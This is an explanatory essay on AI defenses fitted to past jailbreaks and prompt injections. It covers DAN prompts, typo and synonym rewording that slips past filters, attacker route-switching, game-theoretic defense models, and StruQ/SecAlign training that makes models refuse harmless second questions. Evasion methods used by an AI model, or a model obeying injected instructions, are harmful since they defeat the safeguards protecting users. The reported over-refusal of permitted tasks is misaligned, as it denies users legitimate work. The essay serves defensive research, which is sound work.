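# Defenses Fitted to Past Attacks, and How Attackers Adapt to Them

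## How defenses come to be fitted to past attacks

Companies that offer AI chatbots and agents get much of their knowledge about misuse from attacks that have already worked. A developer who learns of a successful attack can block it, train the model to resist it, or adjust a filter to catch it. The result is a *fitted defense*, meaning one designed, trained or tuned on attacks already seen. An attacker who notices the change and does something different is an *adaptive attacker*, whether or not they fully know how the defense works.

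One well-documented case is ChatGPT's response to DAN ("do anything now"), a prompt that tells the model to play a character without rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 prompts of this kind that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They tested 55 of them, five from each of the eleven largest groups of similar prompts, on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. With these prompts, the March 2023 version answered forbidden questions in 68.5% of attempts, the June version in 67.1%, and the November version in 10.3%. Without a jailbreak, all three versions answered about 41% of the forbidden questions, which included legal and political requests that the model had never much resisted. The model had become stricter about the jailbreak prompts but not about the questions themselves, and it even refused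 to add 1 and 1 when the sum appeared inside one of the old jailbreaks.

Shen and colleagues then added typing errors to the prompts. With errors in a tenth of the words, the success rate of the most effective prompt rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. The average across all the prompts rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the number of errors, but stayed well below the 68.5% measured before the update. The apparent safeguard was easy to get around but still useful. OpenAI had not announced one, and its existence is an inference from the refusals.

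### Jailbreaks, injections and filters

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A *universal jailbreak* is a single method that works on a whole class of harmful requests rather than just one. DAN was meant to be universal, since a user could attach any question to it.

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker places text in a model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instruction instead of the user's or developer's. The user is usually the victim. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The applicant can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

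The weakness arises because a language model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. Engineers fixed a similar flaw in databases by making it impossible for a database to run a visitor's input as a command. David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix. If that is right, developers have to lower the risk by other means, and a record of past attacks is an obvious place to start.

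Many of these other means involve a *classifier*, a program that scores each request by how much it looks like an attack. The developer picks a *classifier threshold*, and the system blocks every request that scores above it. A blocked attack is a *true positive*, and a blocked harmless request is a *false positive*. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the system blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks.

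If the developer lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, the filter still blocks everything it blocked before, plus requests that score between 0.5 and 0.8. Some of those requests will be attacks and some will be harmless, so in practice the true positive and false positive rates both rise. The rarer attacks are, the more harmless requests the filter blocks for each additional attack it stops. For example, if 100 of 100,000 requests are attacks, a filter with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% stops 95 attacks and blocks 999 harmless requests. If a lower threshold raises the rates to 98% and 3%, the filter stops three more attacks but blocks almost 2,000 more harmless requests.

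Only a classifier that scores inputs more accurately can avoid this tradeoff, and the improvement tends to hold only on data similar to what it was trained on. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, trained detectors on documents with planted instructions. The detectors rarely raised false alarms on clean documents from the same collection, but raised them more often on clean documents from a different one.

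### Three ways to fit a defense to history

Defenses become fitted to past attacks most directly when developers patch a reported method. The crudest patch is a list of forbidden phrases. In March 2024, after a Microsoft engineer complained to a US regulator about pictures that the company's Copilot image generator would draw, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts that had reportedly produced them. The blocked prompts included a misspelling of "pro choice", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) noted that other prompts still produced violent pictures. David C warns against using phrase lists to defend against prompt injection, because there are endless ways to reword an attack.

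A better patch covers an *attack family*, meaning all the variants of one method. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer can do this from a single example. They took six jailbreak methods and gave the defender one successful prompt from each. A language model then wrote about a thousand imitations per method, and the researchers retrained a filter on these together with harmless requests. The success rate of the original methods fell by a factor of more than 240. The success rate of variants the filter had not seen, such as the same trick with a different code, fell by a factor of more than 15. Simple text patterns also worked well on the original methods but lost much more of their effectiveness on the variants than the retrained filter did. This is about the best case for patching, because one example of each method helped the filter block variants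 it had not seen.

Developers can also generate examples of attacks themselves. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an AI attacker that the company trained to find injections against its browser agent, a model that reads web pages and clicks on the user's behalf. The company trains the agent against the attacks this attacker finds, and can add techniques that it sees real adversaries use. The defense is still based on known attacks, but the company found some of them itself.

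A defense can also become fitted to the position of past attacks, if the known examples all put the injection in the same part of an email, web page or file. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found this in SecAlign, a method that trains models to ignore instructions planted in documents. Its training examples nearly always had the planted instruction at the end, and a model trained on them learned the simpler rule of ignoring whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, the last instruction is often the user's own request. The model completed 15.5% of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, and sometimes returned nothing at all. When the researchers put about half of the planted training instructions at the start, it completed 84.5%. Both versions resisted the benchmark's fixed attacks, with attack success rates of 0% and 1.9%,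 so the poor fit interfered with users' tasks before any attacker had adapted to it.

The third method is to tune a threshold on known attacks. The developer scores a sample of harmless requests and a sample of past attacks, decides how many false positives are tolerable, and sets the threshold to stay within that limit. Peng and colleagues did roughly this when they set their retrained filter to refuse no more requests than the original had.

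At such a threshold, the false positive rate stays roughly where the developer measured it, because harmless users have no reason to change how they write when a filter is added. The true positive rate is less stable because it describes only the attacks in the sample, and attackers have a reason to change theirs. Once they learn to write text that scores like ordinary text, the developer can catch them only by lowering the threshold into the range where harmless text scores. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), many of the injections that evaded the detectors looked so ordinary that no detector could have flagged them without a marked rise in false positives.

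Developers still have sound reasons to fit defenses to past attacks. Only past attacks are available as training data. Money and staff time are limited, so it makes sense to put attacks people already use ahead of those somebody might invent. Developers also can't block every odd request, because harmless users send nearly all requests and must get their answers. The main alternative, a model that resists every attack from the start, has a poor record. Peng and colleagues point out that people have publicly broken even leading defenses within hours of release.

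### What an attacker can do next

An attacker whose method has stopped working can vary it, switch to another method or target, keep trying, or stop. Each choice leaves traces in data, and most of these traces are easy to misread.

When attackers vary an old attack to get past an update, close variants appear soon afterward, often from the same accounts, and the success rate drops and then recovers. The history of DAN fits this pattern. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) reports that older versions of the prompt worked less well because OpenAI had begun to ban their patterns, while the newest version succeeded in all 200 attempts. Variation also worked on a later model. Willison (2026) recorded that in June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused to review faulty code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it. Patches to the software around a model can be bypassed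 in the same way. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* describes how researchers at the security firm Radware got around a restriction that OpenAI had added to stop data leaks, after which OpenAI patched the variant too.

When attackers switch methods, one attack family fades while an unrelated one grows. Shen and colleagues sorted their prompts into 131 groups by similarity of wording. The original DAN group stopped spreading after October 2023, and two of the larger groups first appeared after May. Attackers may have switched methods, but the pattern is equally consistent with old users losing interest and newcomers bringing their own ideas. Telling these explanations apart requires records that follow individual accounts.

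If attackers switch targets, attacks on the defended system should fall and attacks on some other system should rise by a similar amount. Criminologists call the wider phenomenon *displacement*, in which a defense causes attacks to move to another method, target, place or time. A defense can also reduce attacks on targets it did not cover, which is called *diffusion of benefits*. In Shen and colleagues' data, one Discord account quickly carried its prompts over from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. But those models were also new and interesting at the time, so the move is weak evidence of displacement by a defense.

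Persistence appears as many attempts from one account, with the same method and a flat success rate per attempt. It can work even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 63% when *p* = 1% and *n* = 100. An *attack success rate* is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per attempt or per attack goal. In practice, persistent attackers usually vary their method too. Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that kept refining jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, the busiest of which shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

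If attackers stop, attacks fall and do not rise elsewhere. Of the 803 accounts in the same data that shared jailbreak prompts, 632 (79%) did so only once. Someone who posts once may have given up, but may also have got what they wanted, or carried on in private or under another name. Stopping is the hardest of the five to establish, because a defender has to infer it from an absence of recorded attacks, and the records don't include attacks that the defender failed to notice.

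### Broken by someone, or broken by the attackers who come

A *static evaluation* tests a defense on a fixed set of attacks written before the defense existed. In an *adaptive evaluation*, the attacker changes the attack to counter the defense, usually by observing the result and trying again. When the attacks in a static evaluation resemble those used to train the defense, a good score mostly shows that the defense fits past attacks. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defenses adaptively and broke most of them in over 90% of cases, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

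Much published testing falls between the two. Peng and colleagues' unseen variants imitate adaptation, but nobody revised them after seeing the retrained filter. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports an attack that adapted to one layer of a defense. The defense compares each request with a library of known jailbreaks, then applies further checks. The attack swapped synonyms into 1,440 jailbreak prompts to make them less similar to those in the library. Of these, 16.1% got past the lookup, but only 1.4% succeeded against the whole system, compared with 4.9% without rewording. Rewording can evidently weaken an attack as well as disguise it. But the procedure stopped rewording each prompt once it passed the lookup, whereas a determined attacker would have continued until the model complied.

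Even a thorough adaptive evaluation settles only whether a defense can be broken, and Nasr and colleagues explicitly leave aside how hard it is to break. They assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, and for the human part of the work they recruited over 500 people through an online competition. They write that detectors that were defeated under these conditions can still stop some "unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". Laboratory tests alone cannot show whether real attackers are of that sort.

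Let *s*(*a*, *D*) be the chance that attack *a* succeeds against defense *D*. Whether someone can break the defense depends on the largest value of *s*(*a*, *D*) over all possible attacks, and a *minimax defense* makes that value as small as possible. The success rate the defender sees is an average, Σ *p*(*a*) *s*(*a*, *D*), where *p*(*a*) is the share of attempts that use attack *a*. A fitted defense makes this average small for the shares in the historical record. It does well if attackers carry on as before, however bad its worst case is, but if they move to whatever still works, the average climbs toward the worst case. Only observing attackers can show how fast and how far the shares move.

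Whether the average or the worst case deserves more weight depends on the harm. The average is a sensible guide for a chatbot that might swear at a customer, but if one successful attack could be catastrophic, the worst case matters even if few people could reach it. The two are also connected because attackers share prompts, so one skilled person's discovery can become the ordinary attack of many unskilled people. In the data of Shen and colleagues, a typical small group of jailbreak prompts stayed with two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger groups spread on average to 24 accounts and lasted 208 days, possibly because those prompts worked. Some discoverers, though, asked others on Discord to keep their prompts off public platforms to avoid detection.

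## What game theory predicts when attackers can choose

We can use a small model to calculate how far attackers' average success rate against a fitted defense rises toward the worst case as they change methods.

Call each distinct method of attack a *route*. For route *i*, let *p*ᵢ be the share of past attempts that used it, *s*ᵢ the chance that an attempt succeeds without a defense, and *d*ᵢ the fraction of those successes that the defense blocks. An attempt by that route then succeeds with probability *s*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ). If attackers keep their old habits, the success rate per attempt is

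Σ *p*ᵢ *s*ᵢ (1 − *d*ᵢ).

If they all know which route now works best and take it, which game theorists call a *best response*, the success rate is

maxᵢ *s*ᵢ (1 − *d*ᵢ).

### Three routes and a limited budget

Suppose a chatbot faces three kinds of attack: role-play prompts like DAN, requests written in code, and requests split into harmless-looking pieces. The table gives invented figures for a defense fitted to past attacks and for one that spreads its blocking more widely. Each has 115 percentage points of blocking to divide among the three attacks. That total represents whatever limits a real developer, such as staff time or tolerance for false positives.

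| Route | Share of past attempts | Success with no defense | Fitted defense blocks | Success left | Spread defense blocks | Success left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 80% | 60% | 95% | 3% | 50% | 30% |
| Code | 15% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Splitting | 5% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 25% | 30% |

With no defense, 57.5% of attempts succeed. The fitted defense appears to cut this to 10.4%. Its designer had good reason to concentrate on role-play, because each extra percentage point of blocking there lowers the average success rate by 0.48 points, compared with 0.075 for code and 0.02 for splitting. But an attacker who switches from role-play to code or splitting succeeds 40% of the time.

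Under the spread defense, 30% of attempts succeed on every route. No other division of the 115 points does better against attackers who choose the best route, because pushing one route below 30% means taking blocking away from another. But 30% of attempts also succeed under the old mix, almost three times as many as under the fitted defense.

If 30% of the role-play attackers move to code and everyone else stays put, role-play falls to 56% of attempts and code rises to 39%. The fitted defense then lets through 0.56 × 3% + 0.39 × 40% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 19%. That is nearly double the original estimate but still well below the spread defense's 30%. If a fraction *m* of role-play attackers moves, the success rate against the fitted defense is 10.4% + 29.6% × *m*, which reaches 30% when *m* is about two thirds. The fitted defense is the better choice only if fewer attackers than that move.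 Studies of crime and fraud have tried to measure how many do.

### What it costs to switch

Attackers have to find or learn a new method before they can use it. Suppose an attacker plans ten attempts, each costing $1 in time and accounts, and each success is worth $100. Against the fitted defense, staying with role-play earns 10 × ($3 − $1) = $20 on average. Switching to code earns 10 × ($40 − $1) = $390, minus the cost of learning it. The attacker switches if learning costs less than the $370 difference and otherwise stays. If each attempt costs $5 instead, role-play loses money, so the attacker switches if learning costs less than $350 and otherwise gives up.

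The more attempts an attacker plans, the more effort it is worth spending to switch to another attack. Attackers who plan many attempts therefore have the most reason to adapt, while those who plan only a few may well quit.

Attackers' reluctance to switch also lets a developer fit the defense partly to past attacks without driving attackers to other routes. Suppose nobody in the chatbot example will switch for a gain of ten percentage points or less. The developer could then block 62% of role-play, 35% of code and 18% of splitting. Role-play would succeed 23% of the time and the other routes 33%, so nobody would switch, and about 25% of attempts would succeed overall. That beats the spread defense's 30%, but only if the developer has correctly judged how large a gain would make attackers switch.

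*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) gives a fuller theory of switching costs in software security. It starts from the high fixed cost of building an *exploit*, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, rather than the usual assumption that attackers will eventually exploit every flaw they can. In the model, an exploit that works on *N*θ machines at first still works on *N*θe^(−λ*t*) of them at time *t*, where λ is the rate at which owners install the fix. A second exploit for the same software version is expensive to build and reaches few additional machines. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will keep an old exploit until it is no longer profitable, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and rarely attack two flaws in the same version. Records of attacks on users of Symantec's security software broadly matched these predictions.

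The theory covers attackers who go after large numbers of interchangeable victims. Allodi and colleagues exclude specialist groups that pursue a few valuable targets and have the resources to build an attack for each one. Attackers may also have reason to switch to a new attack sooner with chatbots than with installed software. Owners of installed software can take more than six months to fix 90% of vulnerable machines, whereas a company that hosts its own chatbot can update it for everyone at once, so an old jailbreak may stop working overnight.

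Switching to a new attack can also become much easier. Allodi and colleagues note that mass attackers seldom build their own tools and mostly take them from a shared pool. Once somebody publishes a new jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort.

### Filters that anticipate the attacker

Real attackers often edit an attack until it gets through, instead of picking from a fixed list of routes. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between a spam filter and a spammer. The filter scores an email by adding up evidence from its words. Each word changed reduces the spammer's payoff, so the spammer looks for the changes that get the email through with the smallest total loss. If even that loss exceeds the value of delivery, the spammer sends the email unaltered.

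The defender can then improve the filter by reasoning backward from each email that arrives. The improved filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into exactly that text, so an innocent-looking email becomes suspect if a disguised advertisement would look the same.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, that filter missed all 481. The improved filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the improved one missed 164.

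These gains depend on generous assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs, the spammer knows the ordinary filter in full, and nobody has tampered with the training data. The spammer also believes the ordinary filter is still in use, so the improved filter faces exactly the attack its designers expected. In effect, the improved filter is also fitted to an attack, though one that was predicted rather than recorded.

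When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue, it never settled. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail, the filter learned to associate those words with spam, and the spammer dropped them. The filter then began to treat the words as legitimate again, and the spammer went back to them. But Dalvi and colleagues proved that a stable pair of strategies, where neither side gains by changing only its own, always exists in a simplified game where each possible change either has the same fixed cost or is impossible. Finding that pair requires knowing the exact probability of every possible message, which neither side knows in practice.

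*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) lets the attacker move last. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to an action and a follower sees it before responding. Here the leader chooses the email filter that will perform best after the follower responds. The follower responds by altering future emails to minimize its total loss from being blocked and from making the changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats such games as a special case of a wider problem, in which deploying a predictive model changes the data it has to predict.

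Problems with one optimization nested inside another are generally very hard to solve. Brückner and Scheffer proved that this one reduces to a single ordinary optimization under certain conditions. The follower's loss has to be smooth and convex, which roughly means that it curves in only one direction, and the penalty for an alteration has to grow with the square of its size. The follower also has to be able to produce any combination of features. Under these conditions, the follower's best response to a filter with weights *w* is to shift each email's features from φ(*x*) to φ(*x*) + τ*w*, where τ depends on the follower's gains and the penalty for alterations. Standard software can then find a filter that is better than any similar one, though perhaps not the best overall.

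Brückner and Scheffer argue that planning for an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible is often too pessimistic. A fraudster wants profit, and that goal is not the exact opposite of the email provider's. To test this, they trained filters on the oldest emails in four collections and tried them on later ones. In statistically significant comparisons, a filter that modeled the sender's own interests won 48 and lost 9 against one that assumed the worst case. It won 57 and lost 5 against logistic regression, a standard method that ignores attackers. It won 16 and lost 14 against a filter based on a game in which both sides move at once, so most of the benefit came from expecting the sender to respond, whatever the order of moves.

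The spam in these collections was real, but its senders had never seen the filters being tested. The results therefore show that the filters worked well as spam changed over the years, but not how well they would work against someone trying to evade them. In the one collection that covered only about three months, most methods performed about equally.

### When a defender should randomize

Committing to a predictable action can hurt the leader. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock loses to anyone who knows it, but a player who commits to choosing each option a third of the time loses nothing by announcing it. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains that the same is true of the best random mix in every two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. By the *minimax theorem*, the best result a player can guarantee with a random mix is also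 the most they can force the opponent to concede, so they lose nothing by announcing that mix. In other games, commitment can even help. In one example, the leader earns 1 if both players move at once, 2 by committing to a single action, and up to 2.5 by committing to a near-even random choice between two actions.

Randomizing helps only if the follower knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. Conitzer also notes an exception to the advice to play each option in rock-paper-scissors a third of the time. If the opponent always plays scissors, the best reply is to play rock every time. Similarly, the best reply to attackers who never change is a defense fitted to their past attacks.

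Security agencies have more places to protect than guards, so they have good reason to randomize where the guards go. In a *Stackelberg security game*, the defender chooses how likely each target is to have a guard, and the attacker studies these probabilities before choosing a target. The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether it has a guard. *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives a fast way to find the best probabilities. The method adds protection to the most attractive target until it is only as attractive as the next one, then adds protection to both, and continues until the guards run out.

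The same procedure produces the spread defense in the chatbot example. Blocking a sixth of role-play attempts lowers their success rate to 50%, the same as code. Blocking more of both lowers them to 40%, the same as splitting. Blocking more of all three then lowers them to 30%, which uses up the 115 points.

Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that the procedure is optimal if guards are interchangeable and protecting a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. They also show that extra protection on a target the attacker already avoids makes no difference. When attackers can switch freely, blocking a third of role-play attempts is enough to make role-play no better for them than the alternatives. By that reasoning, the fitted defense wastes about 62 of its 95 points on role-play.

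Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) showed in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the defender often doesn't need to know whether the attacker can observe the guards. If a guard who can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of that group, the defender's best strategy against an attacker who watches is also an equilibrium strategy against one who doesn't. The result can fail when the attacker can hit several targets at once, which is a concern for a chatbot whose users can run several jailbreaks in parallel.

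*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) lists several working applications, including checkpoints at Los Angeles airport since 2007 and the scheduling of US air marshals since 2009. These applications show that agencies can use the method, but they do not by themselves show that it reduced attacks.

The case for randomizing an AI filter is weaker, because software can check every request for every known type of attack. Randomizing makes more sense for scarce resources such as human reviewers, who can read only a small fraction of conversations. Chatbot users can also often try again in seconds, whereas someone caught at an airport rarely gets a second chance. If each attempt against the spread defense independently has a 30% chance of success, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success.

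Penalties matter because they lower an attacker's expected gain. In a four-target example from Sinha and colleagues, an attacker who runs into a guard suffers a loss. Two guards, assigned at random with the right probabilities, reduce the attacker's expected gain to zero at every target. Banning accounts after failed attempts could work similarly if new accounts are hard to get.

### Training against the average attack or the worst one

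Developers of image classifiers make the same choice when they train a model. In *adversarial training*, they alter images to fool the model and then teach it to classify the altered images correctly. Some attacks change every pixel slightly and others change a few pixels a lot. A model trained against one kind may remain weak against another.

According to *MultiRobustBench* (2023), Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train against several attack types at once in 2019. Let *L*ᵢ(θ) be the error, or *loss*, of a model with parameters θ under attack type *i*, out of *k* types. Average-case training chooses θ to minimize (1/*k*) Σ *L*ᵢ(θ). Min-max training chooses θ to minimize maxᵢ *L*ᵢ(θ), so it concentrates on whichever attack currently causes the highest loss. According to *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022),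 averaging suits an attacker who picks a type at random, and min-max training suits one who picks the most effective type. Training on a historical record is a form of averaging in which each type's past share *p*ᵢ replaces the equal weight 1/*k*.

In practice the difference can be small. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) reports that min-max training only slightly outperformed averaging against two types of attack, although its weights moved toward the stronger type as intended. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found that neither method reliably minimized the worst case. Training only approximates the min-max solution and can produce unexpected tradeoffs between attacks. The chatbot example avoids this difficulty by assuming that a developer can move blocking freely between routes.

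### When nobody can list all the routes

Suppose the chatbot has a fourth weakness that its developer doesn't know about, and attacks on it succeed 45% of the time under either defense. Once attackers find it, their best option succeeds 45% of the time against both defenses, so the spread defense loses its worst-case advantage. It still lets through 30% of the old mix of attacks, compared with 10.4% for the fitted defense.

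*Machine vs Machine* (2017) points out that a minimax defense computed for too narrow a class of attacks will not be robust to attacks outside it. The highest attack success rate among known routes is therefore only a lower bound on the true worst case. That bound still has some practical value, because finding a new route takes effort. Until someone finds one, the spread defense protects against attackers who switch to another known route.

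Payoffs are uncertain even for known routes. Korzhyk and colleagues call the assumption that both sides know the payoffs "at best an approximation", and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) notes that Brückner and Scheffer's model requires perfect information about the attacker's costs and possible actions. Small errors can matter. If requests in code succeed 70% of the time without a defense, instead of 50%, they still succeed 42% of the time under the spread defense.

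Sinha and colleagues describe remedies such as planning for a range of possible payoffs, or trying different defenses and inferring the payoffs from how a rational attacker responds. Neither helps with a route that is missing from the model.

Real attackers also don't always choose the best option. Many models of security games assume that attackers choose each target with a probability that falls as its protection increases. Sinha and colleagues give one version, in which the probability of attacking target *t* is proportional to e^(*wc* + *a*), where *c* is the chance that the target has a guard, *a* is its attractiveness, and *w* is a negative number estimated from data. In these models, attackers shift gradually as protection changes, as in the example where 30% of them moved.

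Whether the attacker is rational matters more for some defenses than for others. The spread defense's 30% limit holds however the attacker chooses among the three routes, so a developer who wrongly assumes a rational attacker only misses a chance to do better. A filter built around the attacker's own interests has no such guarantee, and Brückner and Scheffer recommend theirs only when the defender can expect the attacker to act rationally to minimize a cost.

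Attackers may also lack information about the defense. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that attackers know a filter perfectly, but they also give efficient methods for learning enough about simple filters by sending test messages and seeing which get through. Secrecy therefore slows attackers much as the effort of switching methods does, since they must spend time and attempts before they can adapt. A developer can slow them further by limiting how many test messages one person can send.

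Defenders facing an open-ended set of attacks can search for new ones automatically. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) describes a defender that anticipates where a jailbreak search is heading and blocks promising prompts in advance. The goal is a local, approximate equilibrium, in which an attacker can gain little from small changes. This doesn't guarantee protection against an attack very different from any the search has reached. Developers can also alternate between finding attacks and retraining, as researchers have done with Go-playing programs, but each round adds only the attacks that a person or program has found.

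## Experiments on defenses that learn where attacks usually appear

In the chatbot example, the developer chose how much of each attack to block. A developer who trains a model to resist attacks has less control, because training finds a rule that fits the developer's examples, and that rule may not be the one the developer intended.

### Training with StruQ and SecAlign

SecAlign builds on StruQ, an earlier defense against prompt injection. Both start from an ordinary training set in which each example has an instruction, some data and a good answer. The instruction might ask for a recipe, and the data might name the dish.

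In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) left half of the training examples unchanged and added an attack to each of the rest that contained data. Half of the attacks added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. The other half added a fake answer first, to make the original task look finished, and then the new instruction. In every case, the model was trained to answer the original instruction. Special markers separated the instruction from the data, and a filter deleted any copies of those markers that an attacker put in the data.

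Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, also gave the model a bad answer to avoid. For each attacked input *x*, they used the answer to the original instruction, *y*⁺, and the answer to the injected one, *y*⁻. Training minimizes

−log σ(β log [π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)]).

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*, and π₀ is the same probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β scales the comparison. The loss falls when the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one.

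In training, StruQ and SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the data. Undefended models are easiest to fool with instructions in that position, and *AgentDojo* (2024) found the same for text that a tool returns to an agent. The end is therefore a natural place to concentrate a defense. Against hand-written attacks there, StruQ cut success rates to 2% or less and SecAlign to zero.

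### When a surface cue predicts the label

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe how such training can go wrong. Let *z* be the label of a training prompt *x*, either "harmless" or "attack", and let φ(*x*) be a surface feature, such as the position of an instruction. A model may learn the surface feature instead of the attacker's intent when

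I(φ(*x*); *z*) ≫ I(intent(*x*); *z*).

The symbol I stands for *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half of the training prompts are attacks. A feature that appears in every attack and no harmless prompt provides 1 bit of information about the label, which is the maximum. A feature that appears in 90% of attacks and 10% of harmless prompts provides 0.53 bits, and one that appears in 60% of attacks and 40% of harmless prompts provides only 0.03. If position provides 0.53 bits and visible bad intent provides 0.03, a model can get most labels right by rejecting whatever appears in the position where attacks usually occur.

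Li and colleagues do not calculate these quantities for real training sets, but the gap is probably large for StruQ and SecAlign. The injected instructions in both training sets are harmless questions, such as whether dinosaurs exist, and come from the same collection as the rest of the data. An instruction's content therefore gives almost no clue to whether it is an attack.

The designers wanted the model to follow instructions in the instruction part of the prompt and ignore any in the data part, which is not quite the same as detecting bad intent. In their training examples, the instruction to ignore is always both in the data part and at the end of the prompt. A model can therefore do equally well on these examples by learning to ignore instructions in the data part or by learning to ignore instructions at the end.

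### Two harmless questions in one prompt

To find out whether defended models had learned to treat text as an attack because of its position, Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and scored the answers separately. They used 1,204 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and 30 competition mathematics problems. They tested two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral. If they could not extract an answer from a response, including an empty one, they counted it as a refusal.

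| Model | Defense | MMLU, question 1 refused | MMLU, question 2 refused | GPQA, question 1 refused | GPQA, question 2 refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 14% | 66% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 4% | 50% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% | 24% | 16% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 14% | 34% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 6% | 74% |

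Accuracy fell along with the response rate. Llama 3 with StruQ got 60% of the first MMLU questions right but only 5% of the second. The mathematics problems are less informative because there were only 15 pairs and no model solved any of them.

The Mistral results of 62.2% and 89.6% are better evidence of a position shortcut than the 90% Llama figure, although the Llama figure is the most striking in the table. In the Llama prompts, the second question was in a section labeled "input", which is StruQ's label for untrusted data. The model may have ignored the question because it was trained to ignore questions there. In the Mistral prompts, both questions were in the same instruction section, so those results are harder to explain that way.

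Li and colleagues describe the undefended baselines as answers to questions asked one at a time, so comparing them with the defended models mixes the effect of the defense with the effect of joining questions. A follow-up test avoided this problem by giving Mistral, with and without StruQ, the same 173 prompts, each containing five MMLU questions. The undefended model kept answering throughout, while the defended model's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onward. *Separator Injection Attack* (2025) also found that Mistral strongly favored the first position after StruQ training.

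However, the models may have learned to stop after one question from the one-answer format of the training examples rather than from the injections. Every StruQ and SecAlign example calls for exactly one answer, including the examples without an attack. Li and colleagues did not include a model trained on the same examples with the injections removed, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from the format.

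### Trigger words and unfamiliar topics

Li and colleagues proposed a similar test for words that are common in attacks, such as "override". It compares a harmless prompt with two altered copies, one containing one of these trigger words and the other a technical term of similar length and grammatical role. If a defense reacts to the trigger word itself, only the copy containing that word should be refused more often than the original.

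The refusal rates they report come from a looser comparison. They asked each model whether a prompt was an injection, using 113 harmless prompts with three trigger words each and a larger set of different, ordinary prompts. Undefended Llama 3 wrongly flagged 8 of the 113, compared with 14 after StruQ training and 18 after SecAlign. Undefended Mistral flagged 3, compared with 17 after StruQ and none after SecAlign. Training therefore made three of the four defended models wrongly flag more of these prompts.

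Separate filters that check a prompt before the model sees it showed much larger increases. LakeraGuard flagged 9.1% of ordinary prompts and 58.5% of those with trigger words, and ProtectAIv2 flagged 13.8% and 53.9%. When the researchers deleted the trigger words, ProtectAIv2's rate fell to 23.8%, so the words account for about 30 points of its 40-point increase. LakeraGuard's rate fell only to 47.7%, so most of its 49-point increase must come from other differences between the two sets of prompts. Li and colleagues write that the matched control words caused no comparable increase, but they don't report the rates for those words.

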